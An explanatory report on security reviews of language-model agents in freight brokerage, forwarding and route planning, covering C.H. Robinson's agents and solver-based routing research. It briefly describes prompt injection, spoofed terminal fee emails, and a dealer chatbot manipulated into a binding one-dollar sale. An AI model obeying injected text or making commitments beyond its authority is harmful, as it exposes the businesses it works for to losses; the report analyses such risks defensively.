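# Security review of language models in logistics, route planning and shipping

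## Where language models enter freight and shipping work

Freight brokers, trucking companies, forwarders and shippers now use language models for much of the office work involved in moving freight: reading documents, answering emails, quoting prices, booking trucks, planning routes and reordering stock. A language model, or LLM, is a program trained to continue text. A model connected to software tools, so that it can send messages or change records as well as answer questions, is called an agent. A security review of such a system takes place before and during use, and examines what the system can get wrong, who can manipulate it, what harm could result and what limits that harm.

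Language models suit freight because so much of the work runs on emails, phone calls, scans and PDF forms. Older software could do little with that material until a clerk had typed the contents into fixed fields. Companies now want the models to do more than read it. The German logistics group DHL ranks agents that plan, decide and carry out tasks among the most significant emerging trends in its Logistics Trend Radar 8.0, according to Logistics Update Africa's *DHL identifies AI, workforce trends shaping logistics*. That ranking reflects where a large company wants to go and doesn't measure how many firms already use such agents. Much of what outsiders know about adoption comes from the companies themselves.

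### One shipment, from request to invoice

In an invented but ordinary case, a pump maker near Stuttgart sells twelve pallets of pumps to a distributor in Columbus, Ohio. The pump maker is the shipper, the company whose goods have to move. Its export clerk emails a freight forwarder, a firm that organises international transport, and asks for a price. The weights are in the body of the email, the dimensions are in an attachment, and the goods will be ready "end of next week". A language model can read all this, fill in a quote request and draft the reply. If the software then sends the quote without an employee checking it, the model has acted, and the customer will expect the forwarder to honour the price.

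The forwarder books space with an ocean carrier (a carrier is any company that physically moves the goods, by ship, truck, rail or air). The shipment's documents now include a commercial invoice, a packing list and a bill of lading, which serves as the carrier's receipt for the cargo. A model can compare these and flag discrepancies, such as twelve pallets on one and eleven on another. The importer also needs a customs broker, who prepares the import declaration and chooses the product code that the duty depends on. A model may suggest this code. DHL's slides for a conference talk, *Unlock the Power of AI in Supply Chain* (2026), list a customs agent as a pilot in the company's forwarding division.

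Once the container reaches an American port, the forwarder asks a freight broker to find a truck for the pumps. Brokers match loads with carriers and earn the difference between what the customer pays and what the carrier charges. They own neither the goods nor the trucks. The broker enters the order in a transportation management system, the software that holds its orders, carriers, prices and shipment status. It then posts the load on a load board, an online marketplace where carriers bid. Carriers send their offers by email, text and telephone.

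Software can now do all of this work. *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, an article on the trade news site FreightWaves, describes an agent sold by the Nevada firm Chain. The agent gathers carriers' offers from load boards and email, checks the carriers through compliance services, negotiates within price limits the broker sets, and enters the finished booking in the transportation management system. If a negotiation goes outside those limits, the agent passes the load to an employee. Chain's chief revenue officer, Kevin Coomes, says that brokers generally keep people involved with high-value freight and hazardous materials, and that early customers aim to automate 20% to 40% of routine loads. He also says that carriers mostly believe they are dealing with their usual broker. This matters for a security review because a carrier who doesn't know that software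 wrote a message has less reason to query a strange one.

The trucking company's dispatcher fits the pumps into a day's route with other stops. Someone books a dock appointment at the distributor's warehouse, and someone calls the driver to ask where he is. Language models already make some of these calls. At the dock, the receiver signs a proof of delivery, the driver photographs it, and the carrier sends an invoice. Another model may check the invoice against the agreed rate and the signed proof of delivery, then clear it for payment. Some weeks later, the distributor's stock system may order more pumps.

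### Four levels of authority

The same model can be used at any of these points. The risk depends on how much authority the company gives the model's output, and product names are a poor guide to that.

**Extracting data from documents.** Deutsche Telekom's *Logistics AI Agent automates processes* describes a phone app for scanning shipping papers. A language model checks whether the form is complete and legible and whether the delivery address exists, and the system passes the data to the company's enterprise resource planning software, which keeps its order and account records. The agent mostly reads documents, but the planning software can start a payment once the goods have arrived. A misread signature or quantity can therefore cause a wrong payment even where the model has no authority to make payments, so a reviewer has to trace the data to whatever acts on it next.

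**Advising a planner.** At this level, software recommends and an employee decides. Brian Gaunt leads digitalisation at DHL Supply Chain, the division that runs warehouses and transport for other companies. In Supply Chain Management Review's *DHL Supply Chain bets on data foundations, robotics, and agentic AI*, he says that software can watch 200 sets of data at once for deviations, which people cannot do. Employees oversee the exceptions and validate the recommendations. Gaunt was speaking of the division's analytics and AI tools in general and did not say which of them contain a language model, but the arrangement is the same either way. Employees can judge the recommendations they see but, as his example implies, would struggle to notice a warning the software failed to raise, because nobody else is watching the 200 data sets.

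**Translating a request for a solver.** A solver is conventional optimisation software that searches for the best plan satisfying stated constraints. Dispatchers use solvers for the vehicle routing problem, which is to assign customers to vehicles and order the stops at the lowest cost, within limits such as truck capacity and delivery times. The solver needs the problem in mathematical form, but a dispatcher might describe it as "all six drops today, nobody over eighteen pallets, the hospital before ten". *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (Xiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models turn such text into an objective and constraints. The solver then looks for the plan x with the lowest cost f(x), subject to inequalities g(x) ≤ 0 and equations h(x) = 0. The capacity rule becomes "pallets on the truck minus 18 ≤ 0", and the rule that each customer gets exactly one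 visit becomes "visits minus 1 = 0". OptiMUS, a current research system, splits long problem descriptions among several agents that check one another's work.

The danger is that the model mistranslates the dispatcher's request. If it turns "before ten" into "after ten", the solver will optimize the plan for the wrong constraint. The usual safeguard is a feasibility check, an ordinary program that tests whether a plan obeys every constraint. The check works only if those constraints come from the dispatcher's original request. If they come from the model's mistranslation, the check will approve the late delivery to the hospital.

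Most evidence on this kind of use comes from laboratories. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 127 reports on language models in road transport and public transit, including freight. Of these, 97 described offline or simulated tests against a quantitative reference. Only one described a live pilot, which involved traffic signals, and none documented sustained routine operation. The review covers published reports, so companies may have such systems in daily use without having documented them. For freight and fleet work, Li and colleagues recommend checking the model's output for feasibility and cost under the actual constraints, then giving it to a fleet planner as a proposal.

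**Acting as an agent.** In November 2025, DHL (2025) announced that DHL Supply Chain had already used telephone and email agents from the startup HappyRobot in several regions to schedule appointments, make follow-up calls to drivers and coordinate urgent warehouse work. HappyRobot's platform connects to DHL's internal systems, and DHL says the agents handle these calls and emails autonomously. The annual volumes in the announcement, hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of voice minutes, are targets. DHL also reports less manual effort and faster responses, but gives no figures for either and no error rate. In later conference slides, DHL credits a calling agent named RUBY Talk with cutting the workload of high-volume manual calls by about 86%, but does not explain the baseline. Because DHL is describing its own product in both sources, they are good evidence that the agents exist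 but weak evidence of how well they work.

An agent that only talks can still cause harm. A wrong appointment sends a truck to a closed dock, and a driver's false "on schedule", once recorded, can hide a missing load for a day. It is also unclear from the word "autonomously" how far staff are involved, since Gaunt describes a human-in-the-loop policy at the same division. The two accounts could both be true if agents complete the routine calls alone and employees take the exceptions. Human oversight would then depend heavily on what counts as an exception and on who or what sorts the calls. If the agent sorts them, a call that it mistakes for routine never reaches a person.

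Gaunt told Supply Chain Management Review that the division also plans to have agents call other agents to get work done. One agent's output then becomes the next agent's input, so an error can pass through several steps before any employee reads it.

### Why distributed operations matter for security

A shipper, forwarder, ocean carrier, port terminal, customs broker, freight broker, trucking company and distributor all handled the pumps. Each has its own software, passwords and standards of care, and none controls all the systems. They share data because the load cannot move otherwise. In announcing its annual threat report, the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), an American trade body, counted carriers, shippers, brokers, logistics providers and technology vendors as part of the modern attack surface, meaning the set of places where an intruder can get in. The *Transportation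 Industry Cybersecurity Trends Report* (2026) treats security as a matter of keeping trucks running, because cargo theft, computer crime and operational disruption have converged.

Most of what a language model reads in freight and shipping work comes from outside the company. Security people call this untrusted input, meaning any email, document, web page, call or data feed whose content an outsider can influence. A company can reduce untrusted input but cannot eliminate it. For example, a broker that ignored every message from unfamiliar carriers would soon run short of trucks.

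Messages from familiar senders can also be fraudulent. Speakers at an NMFTA webinar, reported in Truck News' *Freight fraud evolving as criminals leverage AI, phishing tools*, said that criminals use stolen passwords to pose as real carriers and brokers, and that some send convincing messages from inside a company's own systems. The speakers advised assuming that a break-in will happen and limiting its reach by restricting access, adding verification before high-risk actions, and making sure that one compromised account cannot expose the whole operation. The same advice applies to an agent's accounts, such as its mailbox and its login to the transportation management system.

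### Two families of failure

Some failures happen without anyone trying to deceive the system. Suppose the pump maker's packing list gives the collection date as 04/11, meaning 4 November, and a model at the American broker records 11 April. The document correctly followed the date format used in the country that issued it. A tired clerk could make the same mistake, but a model may repeat it on every similar document until somebody notices. Companies can look for this kind of failure by running the system on a large sample of ordinary documents and counting the errors.

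In the other family, someone has arranged the input so that the system, or the employee, will do what he wants. The example in FreightWaves' *Inside a call with a freight scammer* involves only people. A caller claimed a connection to a legitimate carrier and gave vague answers about the driver and the truck. When pressed on whether the shipment would arrive, he admitted that it was gone. He also said that his side had held the carrier's email account and could sometimes receive the verification calls meant for the carrier. If the thief's claims are true, these methods defeat a check that many offices would consider careful. An agent that confirmed a carrier by writing to its usual address would get a prompt and reassuring reply from the thief. Independent verification reduces this risk by confirming a request through a channel that the requester did not supply, such as a telephone number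 from an official register, though it can still fail if someone has redirected the line.

Language models can be manipulated with false facts and also through prompt injection, in which text in an input works as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no authority to give one.

A system's accuracy on ordinary documents does not show how well it will handle manipulated ones, because attackers choose which documents to submit. A system that reads 99 out of 100 bills of lading correctly may fail every time on one design of forgery, and a gang that discovers this will use only that design. The outcome alone may not show whether a failure was an ordinary error or the result of manipulation. DHL warns its customers about a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a sport utility vehicle for one dollar and said the deal was binding. Such an offer could result from a misread price list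 or from a customer talking the chatbot into it, and the dealer would need a record of the conversation to tell which.

### What a security review asks

A reviewer can begin with five questions, applied here to two of the systems above. The answers are inferences from the vendors' product descriptions, since neither vendor has published an incident.

| Question | Deutsche Telekom's document reader | Chain's booking agent |
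|---|---|---|
| What enters? | Phone scans of papers that other firms filled in | Offers from load boards, emails and texts |
| What may the system do? | Write to company records, which can start a payment | Agree a price and book a carrier |
| What does the worst action cost? | Payment for goods that never came | The whole load, if the carrier is an impostor |
| Can staff undo it? | Easily, until the money leaves | Easily, until pickup |
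| Who would notice? | Warehouse staff, if someone compares their count with the scan | The receiver, when no truck arrives |

The answers help to choose the controls. Price limits like those Chain describes are hard limits, which many sources call guardrails. Ordinary software enforces them outside the model, so no email can persuade the agent to exceed them. They protect the broker from overpaying but not from an impostor, who has no reason to haggle and will accept the first price within the limit. To stop an impostor, the broker depends on checking the carrier's identity and, for valuable loads, on human approval, a rule that a named person must accept the booking before it takes effect. Approval has to come this early because, as FreightWaves reports, freight is next to impossible to recover once a thief has collected it under a stolen identity.

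As automation succeeds, it gets harder to say who would notice a problem. A clerk who types in bills of lading may also know that a particular customer never ships on a Sunday. Before removing her from the process, a company can run the new system in shadow mode, where it handles live cases but its outputs don't take effect, and compare its results with hers. Once she is no longer involved, the company needs another person or program to catch anomalies such as a Sunday shipment from that customer.

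## C.H. Robinson's freight agents

C.H. Robinson, based in Minnesota, is the largest freight broker in the United States and one of the ten largest ocean forwarders, according to S&P Global (2025). It managed about 37 million shipments for 75,000 customers in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. The company has built language-model agents for much of the correspondence and record-keeping this work requires. Most public information about the agents comes from the company, a software supplier or journalists who interviewed C.H. Robinson's managers, so the date and wording of each company claim matter.

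### What the agents do

**Quotes.** A customer can request a truck price by email. An agent recognises the request, passes it to the company's pricing software and emails back the price. This takes 32 seconds, according to C.H. Robinson's *What Is Lean AI?*, an undated company article. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, an interview from early 2026, chief financial officer Damon Lee said the North American trucking division receives about 600,000 quote requests a year. He said employees used to take 17 to 20 minutes to reply and could answer only 60% to 65% of requests, whereas the agent answers all of them. Because separate software calculates the price, the language model's main risk is misreading the request, for instance by taking the wrong town as the destination.

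**Orders.** Another agent reads emailed orders and their attachments and enters them in Navisphere, the company's transportation management system. In June 2025 C.H. Robinson said the agent processed 5,500 truckload orders a day, taking about 90 seconds each, and saved 600 hours of labour a day. LangChain (2025), whose software tools C.H. Robinson used to build the agent, had already published the 5,500 figure in March. According to LangChain, customers sent 15,000 emails a day containing shipping requests, some with handwritten notes on PDFs, and an employee needed about seven minutes to turn one into an order. At that rate, 5,500 orders would take about 640 hours, so the claimed saving appears to be the time staff would have spent entering the orders, with nothing deducted for correcting the agent's mistakes.

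**Appointments and carriers.** Once an order exists, an agent chooses a pickup or delivery time and requests it from the warehouse. C.H. Robinson (2026) said on 12 March that it had automated appointments at 42,000 locations; the undated article gives 43,000. The company then offers the load to trucking companies. Software recommends loads to individual carriers, and C.H. Robinson says that carriers book the recommended loads four times faster. According to the annual report, the company uses an outside service to confirm that each American carrier has a licence, insurance and federal authority to operate. Those checks establish that the carrier is genuine, but someone else may be using its name.

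In less-than-truckload freight, one truck carries goods for several customers, and a missed pickup delays the others. In January 2026, C.H. Robinson announced two AI agents to deal with missed pickups. One calls the carrier to ask what happened, and the other decides what to do next. Together they can handle 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. FreightWaves reported that month that, according to the company, the agents had automated 95% of checks on missed pickups and unnecessary return trips had fallen by 42%.

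**Ocean, air and customs.** On 26 October 2026 C.H. Robinson announced that it had extended the agents to international forwarding. The company started in 2025 with price quotes to customers in the United States and Canada for ocean shipments too small to fill a container. The agents now also quote for full containers and air cargo, and serve customers in Mexico, Europe, Latin America and Oceania. C.H. Robinson says they have produced over 80,000 quotes for more than 3,600 customers, and that a quote takes two or three minutes instead of a day for air and two to three days for ocean. In the customs department, software sorts more than four dozen types of document and extracts the data, which has cut the time spent by 23%.

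C.H. Robinson began using agents for ocean bookings in China in August 2026 and expects to use them worldwide in early 2027. In the October release, Mike Neill, the chief technology officer, says that ten years of web forms and data links had automated only about 5% of ocean and air booking requests because the customer accepts the quote but the customer's suppliers make the bookings, and one customer may have 50 suppliers. This matters for security because many of the people writing to the booking agents are not C.H. Robinson's customers, so an agent has to determine whether a factory that has not contacted it before is entitled to book on a customer's account.

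### The planner and the number of agents

In August C.H. Robinson (2025) launched the Always-on Logistics Planner, software that coordinates the separate agents. It began as a premium service for customers of Managed Solutions, the division that runs transport operations for shippers. C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI*, a set of slides from May 2026, shows the planner directing seven groups of agents, which handle quotes, orders and bookings, appointments, carrier assignment, tracking, documents and settlement. The appointment agent starts when an order is finished, and the load is offered to carriers when the appointment is confirmed.

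Coordination of this kind saves waiting time, but it also lets a false record spread to more agents. Suppose a carrier's clerk reads the wrong line on his screen and tells the telephone agent that a shipment left at 12:03, when it is still on the dock. If the agent records a pickup, nobody sends another truck, the customer hears that the goods are moving, and the settlement agent may treat the collection as done. This can happen even when every agent after the first works correctly from the information it receives.

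In May, C.H. Robinson (2026) added a second layer, the Lean AI Engineer, which analyzes the planner's results and adapts the logic behind later decisions. If the results contain false pickups, the software may learn from them.

The company's count of its agents varies. It reported more than 30 in June 2025 and "dozens" when it launched the planner that August. The annual report for 2025 gives more than 30. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported hundreds on 11 March, as did the slides in May. But in June, Herrera (2026) again reported more than 30 in *Tech leaders argue AI’s real future Is task augmentation, not mass layoffs*, an article on a conference appearance by the chief executive, Dave Bozeman. Growth can't explain why the number rose in March and fell in June. The smaller figure may count finished products and the larger one their components, since the October release mentions "agents and subagents"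 and says that a single shipping task can need over a dozen agents. C.H. Robinson doesn't explain the difference in that release. A reviewer would want to know how many of the agents can send messages or change records, which neither count shows.

C.H. Robinson (2025) announced in April that its agents had performed over three million shipping tasks, including more than a million quotes and a million orders. The undated article repeats the three million figure as though it were current.

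### Did the agents improve truckload service?

The company's most substantial evidence of a benefit to customers is its own analysis of truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026, which covered two of its more mature agents, those for orders and appointments. On average, shipments that these agents handled had 11% faster "speed to market" and 7% better on-time pickup. The largest improvements were 23% and 35%. C.H. Robinson published the averages on 12 March 2026 and described them as statistically significant relationships. In its press release on 11 March, it gave only the largest improvements, as "up to" figures, and said that using the agents had "resulted in" the gains.

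The published analysis supports only the first wording. It shows that shipments handled by agents went better. Two possible explanations are that the agents improved the shipments or that they received easier ones.

An invented example shows how the second explanation could produce the whole 7%. Suppose that easy shipments leave on time in 95% of cases and difficult ones in 75%, whoever processes the order. If 80% of the agents' shipments are easy and 20% difficult, their on-time rate is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 91%. If employees get an even mixture, their rate is 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 75% = 85%. The agents' rate is then 7% higher (91 / 85 ≈ 1.07), although they have made no difference to any shipment.

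Some sorting of this kind is likely, given what C.H. Robinson has disclosed about its process. In March 2025 the order agent created 5,500 truckload orders a day while 15,000 request emails came in. Some of the remaining emails will have concerned LTL freight or other services, so the gap does not measure how many requests the agent could not handle. Still, a complete request in a familiar layout is easier to automate than a photograph of a handwritten note, and a customer who sends one may also have the freight ready on time. The slides show account teams setting up the order agent for each customer and the appointment agent for each location, and a sensible team would start with steady customers and well-run warehouses.

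Timing is another difficulty, because if the agents' share of the work grew during those two years, the shipments they handled will tend to come from the later months, when other things had also changed. *What Is Lean AI?* describes a soft freight market and a new management system that Bozeman introduced after he became chief executive in 2023. Both could affect punctuality. The freight may have changed too, because the company now answers the third of quote requests that it used to miss or answer late. Outsiders can't tell whether the business won that way is easier or harder to move.

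Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. It does not show whether the difference is important or what caused it. At 5,500 orders a day, the company handles more than a million such orders a year, enough for even a trivial difference to be statistically significant. C.H. Robinson's accounts of 11 and 12 March omit the sample size, the method, whether the analysis compared shipments of similar difficulty, and which group of shipments achieved the 35%. If the analysts divided the data by customer or by route, the best result may come from a small group that did well by chance that year.

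Some of the gain is still probably real. LangChain reports that an emailed request could wait up to four hours before an employee reached it. Entering the order sooner gives C.H. Robinson a wider choice of appointments and more time to find a good carrier, which is the company's own explanation for the gain. To measure the effect, the company could randomly assign orders that the agent can process to either the agent or employees, so that both groups contain similar freight. Orders that the agent started but had to give up would need to stay in its group, or that group would again contain easier orders.

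Measuring on-time pickup can also miss the agent's own mistakes. If an agent reads Tuesday as Thursday and books a truck that arrives on time on Thursday, a measure based on the recorded appointment will count the pickup as a success, even though the customer waited two extra days.

### A price from Shanghai

The October 2026 release contains the company's most detailed account of agents at work. Mike Short, who runs the forwarding division, uses a shipment out of Shanghai as an example. One agent has to work out which of two ports the shipper means. The drive to one of them is longer and includes a toll. The 43 terminals charge different fees, which change constantly, so another agent checks their websites every day and watches incoming email for fee notices. Without the agents, employees in two time zones would have to call the terminals for each quote.

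The table has separate entries for what comes from outside the company and what the software has to infer. The possible errors are deductions from Short's description, and the release reports no cases of them.

| Step | Untrusted input | Inferred fact | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the port | The shipper's request | Which of the two ports the shipper means | Wrong haulage, toll and terminal fees in that quote; a container at the wrong port if the booking repeats the mistake |
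| Check terminal websites | Web pages run by the terminals | Which fee applies to this container on this date | A wrong fee in every quote that uses the terminal |
| Read fee notices | Emails that appear to come from terminals | Who really sent the notice, and when the new fee starts | A false or premature fee in every quote that uses the terminal |
| Calculate and send the quote | Nothing new, but all the inputs above | That the port, route and fees belong together | A wrong price, which the customer may accept within minutes |

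A mistake about the port usually affects one quote, and the shipper may notice it if the quote names the port. A mistake about a fee is harder to notice because the shipper doesn't know what the terminal charges, and it affects every quote that draws on the same record. If a terminal in the destination country raises its fee by $40 and the agent misses the change, each container passing through will cost the company $40 more than it allowed for. The company would normally discover this from the terminal's bill, but Short puts the voyage at 15 to 35 days, so the agents could issue low quotes for weeks before the first bill arrives.

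An outsider could also exploit the fee notices, since anyone can write an email that claims to come from a terminal. A competitor might want to make C.H. Robinson's prices look high, or a shipper might want them low. This risk is plausible, but there is no documented case. Independent verification would work here, with the company changing the stored fee only if the email matches the terminal's official website. Ordinary software can also hold any fee that has jumped by more than a set percentage until an employee checks it. The release does not mention whether C.H. Robinson does either.

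The agents infer more when the shipper names no port, as in Short's other example of freight from a German factory to a retailer in Chicago. An agent may suggest Hamburg or Bremerhaven, or Rotterdam because ships sail from there more often, and it can also suggest the inland route and the port of arrival. A reasonable suggestion may still be unsuitable, for example because the shipper's insurance excludes barges. Showing the assumptions next to the price would let the shipper correct them before booking.

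### Where people come in

C.H. Robinson says in the October release that the new agents do not sacrifice human oversight. The form of oversight varies with the task, and the May slides are the best guide to it. For quotes, the account team sets a pricing strategy in advance, the agent emails the price to the customer, and the team then gives feedback in a step labelled "Human in the Loop". This supervision is useful because the feedback may improve later quotes, but the team does not approve each price before the customer receives it.

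The slides show the account team setting up and maintaining the models for orders and appointments, but they don't show anyone approving individual orders. In the missed-pickup process, people handle the exceptions, as at DHL Supply Chain. But the clerk who misread his screen gave a clear, ordinary answer, so the call would not be passed to a person.

Customs brokers appear better placed to stop errors, since they can check the data before it goes to the authorities. According to the October release, the agents prepare the documents so that the company's brokers can concentrate on validation and compliance.

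C.H. Robinson's Managed Solutions division offers fourth-party logistics, or 4PL, in which the company manages a shipper's logistics as a whole. According to the May 2026 release, the technology autonomously handles 92% of 4PL shipments, including exceptions and payments to carriers. The figure does not cover the company's other freight. Jordan Kass, the division's president, says the system will also repair itself without an alert or an employee noticing the fault first. That would shorten some breakdowns, but employees would not learn of the faults unless the system kept a record of its repairs and someone read it.

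Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle* includes the claim that an agent that looks up commodity classes can check its own work. This may catch a mistake in the search, but it is less likely to help if the customer's description was wrong, because the agent will be checking its answer against the same description.

### Disclosed risks and missing results

C.H. Robinson's annual report for 2025 has a risk factor on artificial intelligence, much of which is about falling behind. The company might fail to integrate the technology, keep up with its development or attract the necessary staff. The risk factor also lists regulation, litigation, privacy, ethical concerns, confidentiality, damage to reputation and security, and says that nobody can predict all the risks. A separate passage on computer security says that automation and outside technology may increase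 the company's exposure. It adds that attackers have breached or disrupted systems before, with no material financial effect, and that the company may not detect an incident immediately.

Neither passage mentions an agent that misreads an order or acts on a false message, so a customer cannot learn from these passages how the company deals with such errors. The omission does not show that the engineers have neglected the problem, because lawyers write risk factors to warn investors in broad terms.

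The report describes a substantial conventional security programme. C.H. Robinson regularly runs vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, in which testers try to break into its systems. Outside auditors perform SOC 2 Type 2 audits, which examine whether a company's safeguards worked over a period of time. The cybersecurity section includes no results for any of these tests and no information on whether testers tried to manipulate the agents through emails, documents or calls.

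Results for the agents are just as scarce. The March and October 2026 releases, the May slides and *What Is Lean AI?* contain no error rates for quotes, orders, appointments or bookings. They also omit how often employees override an agent and how many cases the agents pass to people. The company probably has at least some of these numbers, because LangChain says its tools helped the development team quantify errors in order entry.

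At 5,500 orders a day, a 1% error rate would mean 55 wrong orders, and a 0.1% rate would mean five or six. Employees could probably correct five before the trucks left, but whether they could find 55 depends on how many the system flags. A customer considering the service would have to ask C.H. Robinson for the error rate and the share of errors flagged.

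## Route planning with a language model and a solver

C.H. Robinson has published no error rates for its agents, but researchers have measured how well language models plan routes, because an ordinary program can check any route plan against the rules of the problem. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models that used optimisation software did much better than models that wrote routes unaided, which did poorly. However, a model can give the software the wrong problem, and the resulting plan may look cheaper than the correct one.

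### The problem and its formulation

Dantzig and Ramser introduced the vehicle routing problem in 1959 as "The Truck Dispatching Problem", according to *Learning for routing* (Zhou, Lischka and colleagues, 2025). In the basic version, the capacitated vehicle routing problem, identical vehicles leave one depot, deliver to customers with known demands, and return. Each customer gets exactly one visit and no vehicle may carry more than its capacity. The planner wants the lowest total travel cost.

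In an invented example, a depot sits on a straight road. Customers A, B and C are 3, 4 and 5 km east of it and want 4, 5 and 3 pallets. Customer D is 6 km west of it and wants 6 pallets. Each vehicle holds 10 pallets, and the aim is to drive as few kilometres as possible.

Xiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, give the standard formulation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

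```
minimise    Σ c_ij x_ij              over all arcs (i, j)
subject to  x(δ⁺(i)) = 1             for every customer i
            x(δ⁻(i)) = 1             for every customer i
            x(δ⁺(S)) ≥ ⌈q(S) / Q⌉    for every non-empty group S of customers
            x_ij = 0 or 1            for every arc (i, j)
```

An arc (i, j) is a direct drive from place i to place j, where each place is the depot or a customer. Its cost is c_ij, so the arc from A to D costs 9. The decision variable x_ij is 1 if a vehicle makes that drive and 0 otherwise. The sign Σ means "add up", so the top line is the total cost of the drives in the plan.

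The symbol δ⁺(i) stands for the arcs that leave place i, and δ⁻(i) for the arcs that enter it. Writing x in front of either symbol gives the number of those arcs the plan uses. The two equations therefore require a vehicle to enter and leave each customer exactly once.

The inequality expresses the capacity rule. S is any group of customers, q(S) is their combined demand, Q is the capacity of one vehicle, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number. For A, B and C, q(S) is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so ⌈12 / 10⌉ = 2 and at least two routes must leave the group. The inequality also rules out a loop from B to C and back to B that never visits the depot, because no arc would leave that pair.

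The number of possible plans grows rapidly as customers are added. If capacity is ignored, there are 73 ways to divide four customers into ordered routes, about 59 million ways for ten customers, and about 3.3 × 10²⁰ for twenty. The number of capacity rules also grows rapidly, because each group of customers has its own inequality. Four customers form 15 groups, and fifty form about 10¹⁵.

Exact solvers avoid checking every plan by splitting the problem into parts and calculating a lower bound for each, meaning a cost that no plan in that part can beat. If the bound is no better than the cost of a plan the solver already has, the solver discards the part. Once no parts remain, the solver has proved that its best plan is optimal. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time on the hardest cases. Zhou and colleagues say the best exact algorithms can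 solve problems with up to a few hundred customers. For larger problems, companies use heuristics, which are search methods that find good plans without proving that nothing better exists.

### A saving that comes from a lost constraint

The best feasible plan in the example totals 28. A, B and C need 12 pallets in total, so two trips must go east. One must reach C, a round trip of 10, and the other must reach at least A, a round trip of 6. The trip to D adds 12. In one plan with this total, one vehicle takes 8 pallets to B and C, another goes to A and a third goes to D.

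Suppose a language model writes the formulation and drops the capacity rule by putting 1 where ⌈q(S) / Q⌉ should be. The solver can now serve A, B and C on one route for 10 and D on another for 12. The total of 22 looks like a 21% saving on the true minimum of 28, but the eastbound vehicle would have to carry 12 pallets, which exceeds its capacity.

The solver will also prove that 22 is optimal. Any plan has to reach C and return, which adds 10, and reach D and return, which adds 12, so no plan can total less than 22. The proof is correct, but it applies to a problem without a capacity limit, which is not the problem the dispatcher needs to solve.

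The same thing happens with any lost constraint. Removing a rule can add plans to the set the solver chooses from but never takes any away, so the apparent cost of the cheapest plan either falls or stays the same. If a company asked a model for ten formulations and kept the one with the cheapest plan, it would be favoring formulations that leave out constraints.

If the loaders notice the problem and send C's pallets on a separate vehicle, the saving disappears, because the three routes cost 8, 10 and 12, or 30 in all, which is more than the correct plan would have cost. If they don't notice, an overloaded truck leaves the loading dock.

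Testing the formulation on one day's orders may not reveal the fault. On a day when the company has vehicles that hold 12 pallets, the faulty formulation produces a correct plan at the correct cost of 22. The error appears only when the company uses a smaller vehicle. *ORGEval* (2025) gives a similar example from car production, in which a model's formulation includes a made-up limit of 40 cars. As long as demand is no more than 40, the right and wrong formulations give the same number of cars and the same revenue of $2,000.

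### What the language model does

Xiu and colleagues reviewed more than 60 studies of language models in vehicle routing and classified the model's role in each as modeler, designer or coordinator.

A modeler, such as OptiMUS, translates the dispatcher's request into a formulation for a solver. The survey warns of reversed constraints, wrong index ranges (such as a rule that covers customers 1 to 19 when there are 20) and variables that don't mean what the business rule means. Some of these mistakes crash the code or give the solver contradictory rules. *SemOPT* (2026) classes these visible failures as syntactic errors. It classes an error as semantic if the code runs and returns a value but the formulation doesn't match the request. The lost capacity rule is a semantic error, so the solver cannot catch it. Catching it takes an independent feasibility check or a planner who reads the formulation.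 DRoC, a routing system, tries to prevent such errors by breaking a compound rule into parts, looking up a template for each part in an external library and combining the templates.

A language model can design either a search method or the routes themselves. To develop a search method, the model proposes a program, an evaluator runs it on sample problems, and the results guide the next attempt. In a system called G-LNS, the model writes only the operations that remove customers from a plan and put them back elsewhere, which makes invalid programs less likely. An evaluator that tests feasibility will catch a program that crashes or overloads a vehicle, but it may miss one that does well on the samples and badly on larger problems. A company should therefore also test the program on new problems as large as its own.

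Recent models have become good at designing algorithms for at least some tasks. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) includes results on five inventory problems, each with a different delay between order and delivery. Algorithms designed by GPT-5.6 Sol led to costs roughly 2.5% to 4% lower than the best benchmark policy on each problem, while those designed by the older GPT-5.1 led to costs about 9% to 20% higher. The gain may not carry over to routing, but the difference between the models is a reason to read older routing results with caution.

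Early researchers often had the model write the routes directly. In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old. On small tours, 85.63% of its answers obeyed the constraints, rising to 95.38% when the model also checked its own work. Most of the models they tried struggled beyond 15 to 20 cities, skipping some or visiting them twice. A program that compares the route with the list of stops catches both errors.

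A coordinator decides which tools to run and passes results from one to the next. It might extract the constraints, call a solver, request a feasibility check and explain the plan to the dispatcher. An early mistake, like the false pickup record in the C.H. Robinson example, affects every later step. The coordinator could also send the solver yesterday's orders, or release a plan that had failed its check. Ordinary software can prevent this by blocking any plan that hasn't passed a check against today's orders. Xiu and colleagues found few systematic tests of coordinators on routing problems, so the argument for using them relies mostly on system designs and on results from other kinds of optimisation.

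### The survey's two experiments

Xiu and colleagues also ran their own comparisons, the first on randomly generated capacitated problems with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 customers. They measured each method's gap, the percentage by which its cost exceeded that of PyVRP, a conventional heuristic solver. PyVRP's own gap is zero by definition, though its plans are not proven optimal. The table gives gaps and running times for seven of the methods at three sizes.

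| Method | How it plans | 20 customers | 100 customers | 500 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyVRP | Conventional search | 0% (34 s) | 0% (345 s) | 0% (2,303 s) |
| OR-Tools | Conventional software | 4.50% (1 s) | 9.55% (15 s) | 8.87% (421 s) |
| From Words to Routes | Language model writes the routes | 21.90% (28 s) | 45.03% (115 s) | No valid result |
| ReEvo | Language model writes the search program | 13.87% (44 s) | 31.32% (210 s) | 43.78% (1,939 s) |
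| G-LNS | Language model writes two search operations | 5.83% (under 1 s) | 12.91% (26 s) | 10.30% (3,436 s) |
| HeuriGym | Language model writes and revises a program after test runs | 3.48% (2 s) | 3.63% (4 s) | 3.73% (570 s) |
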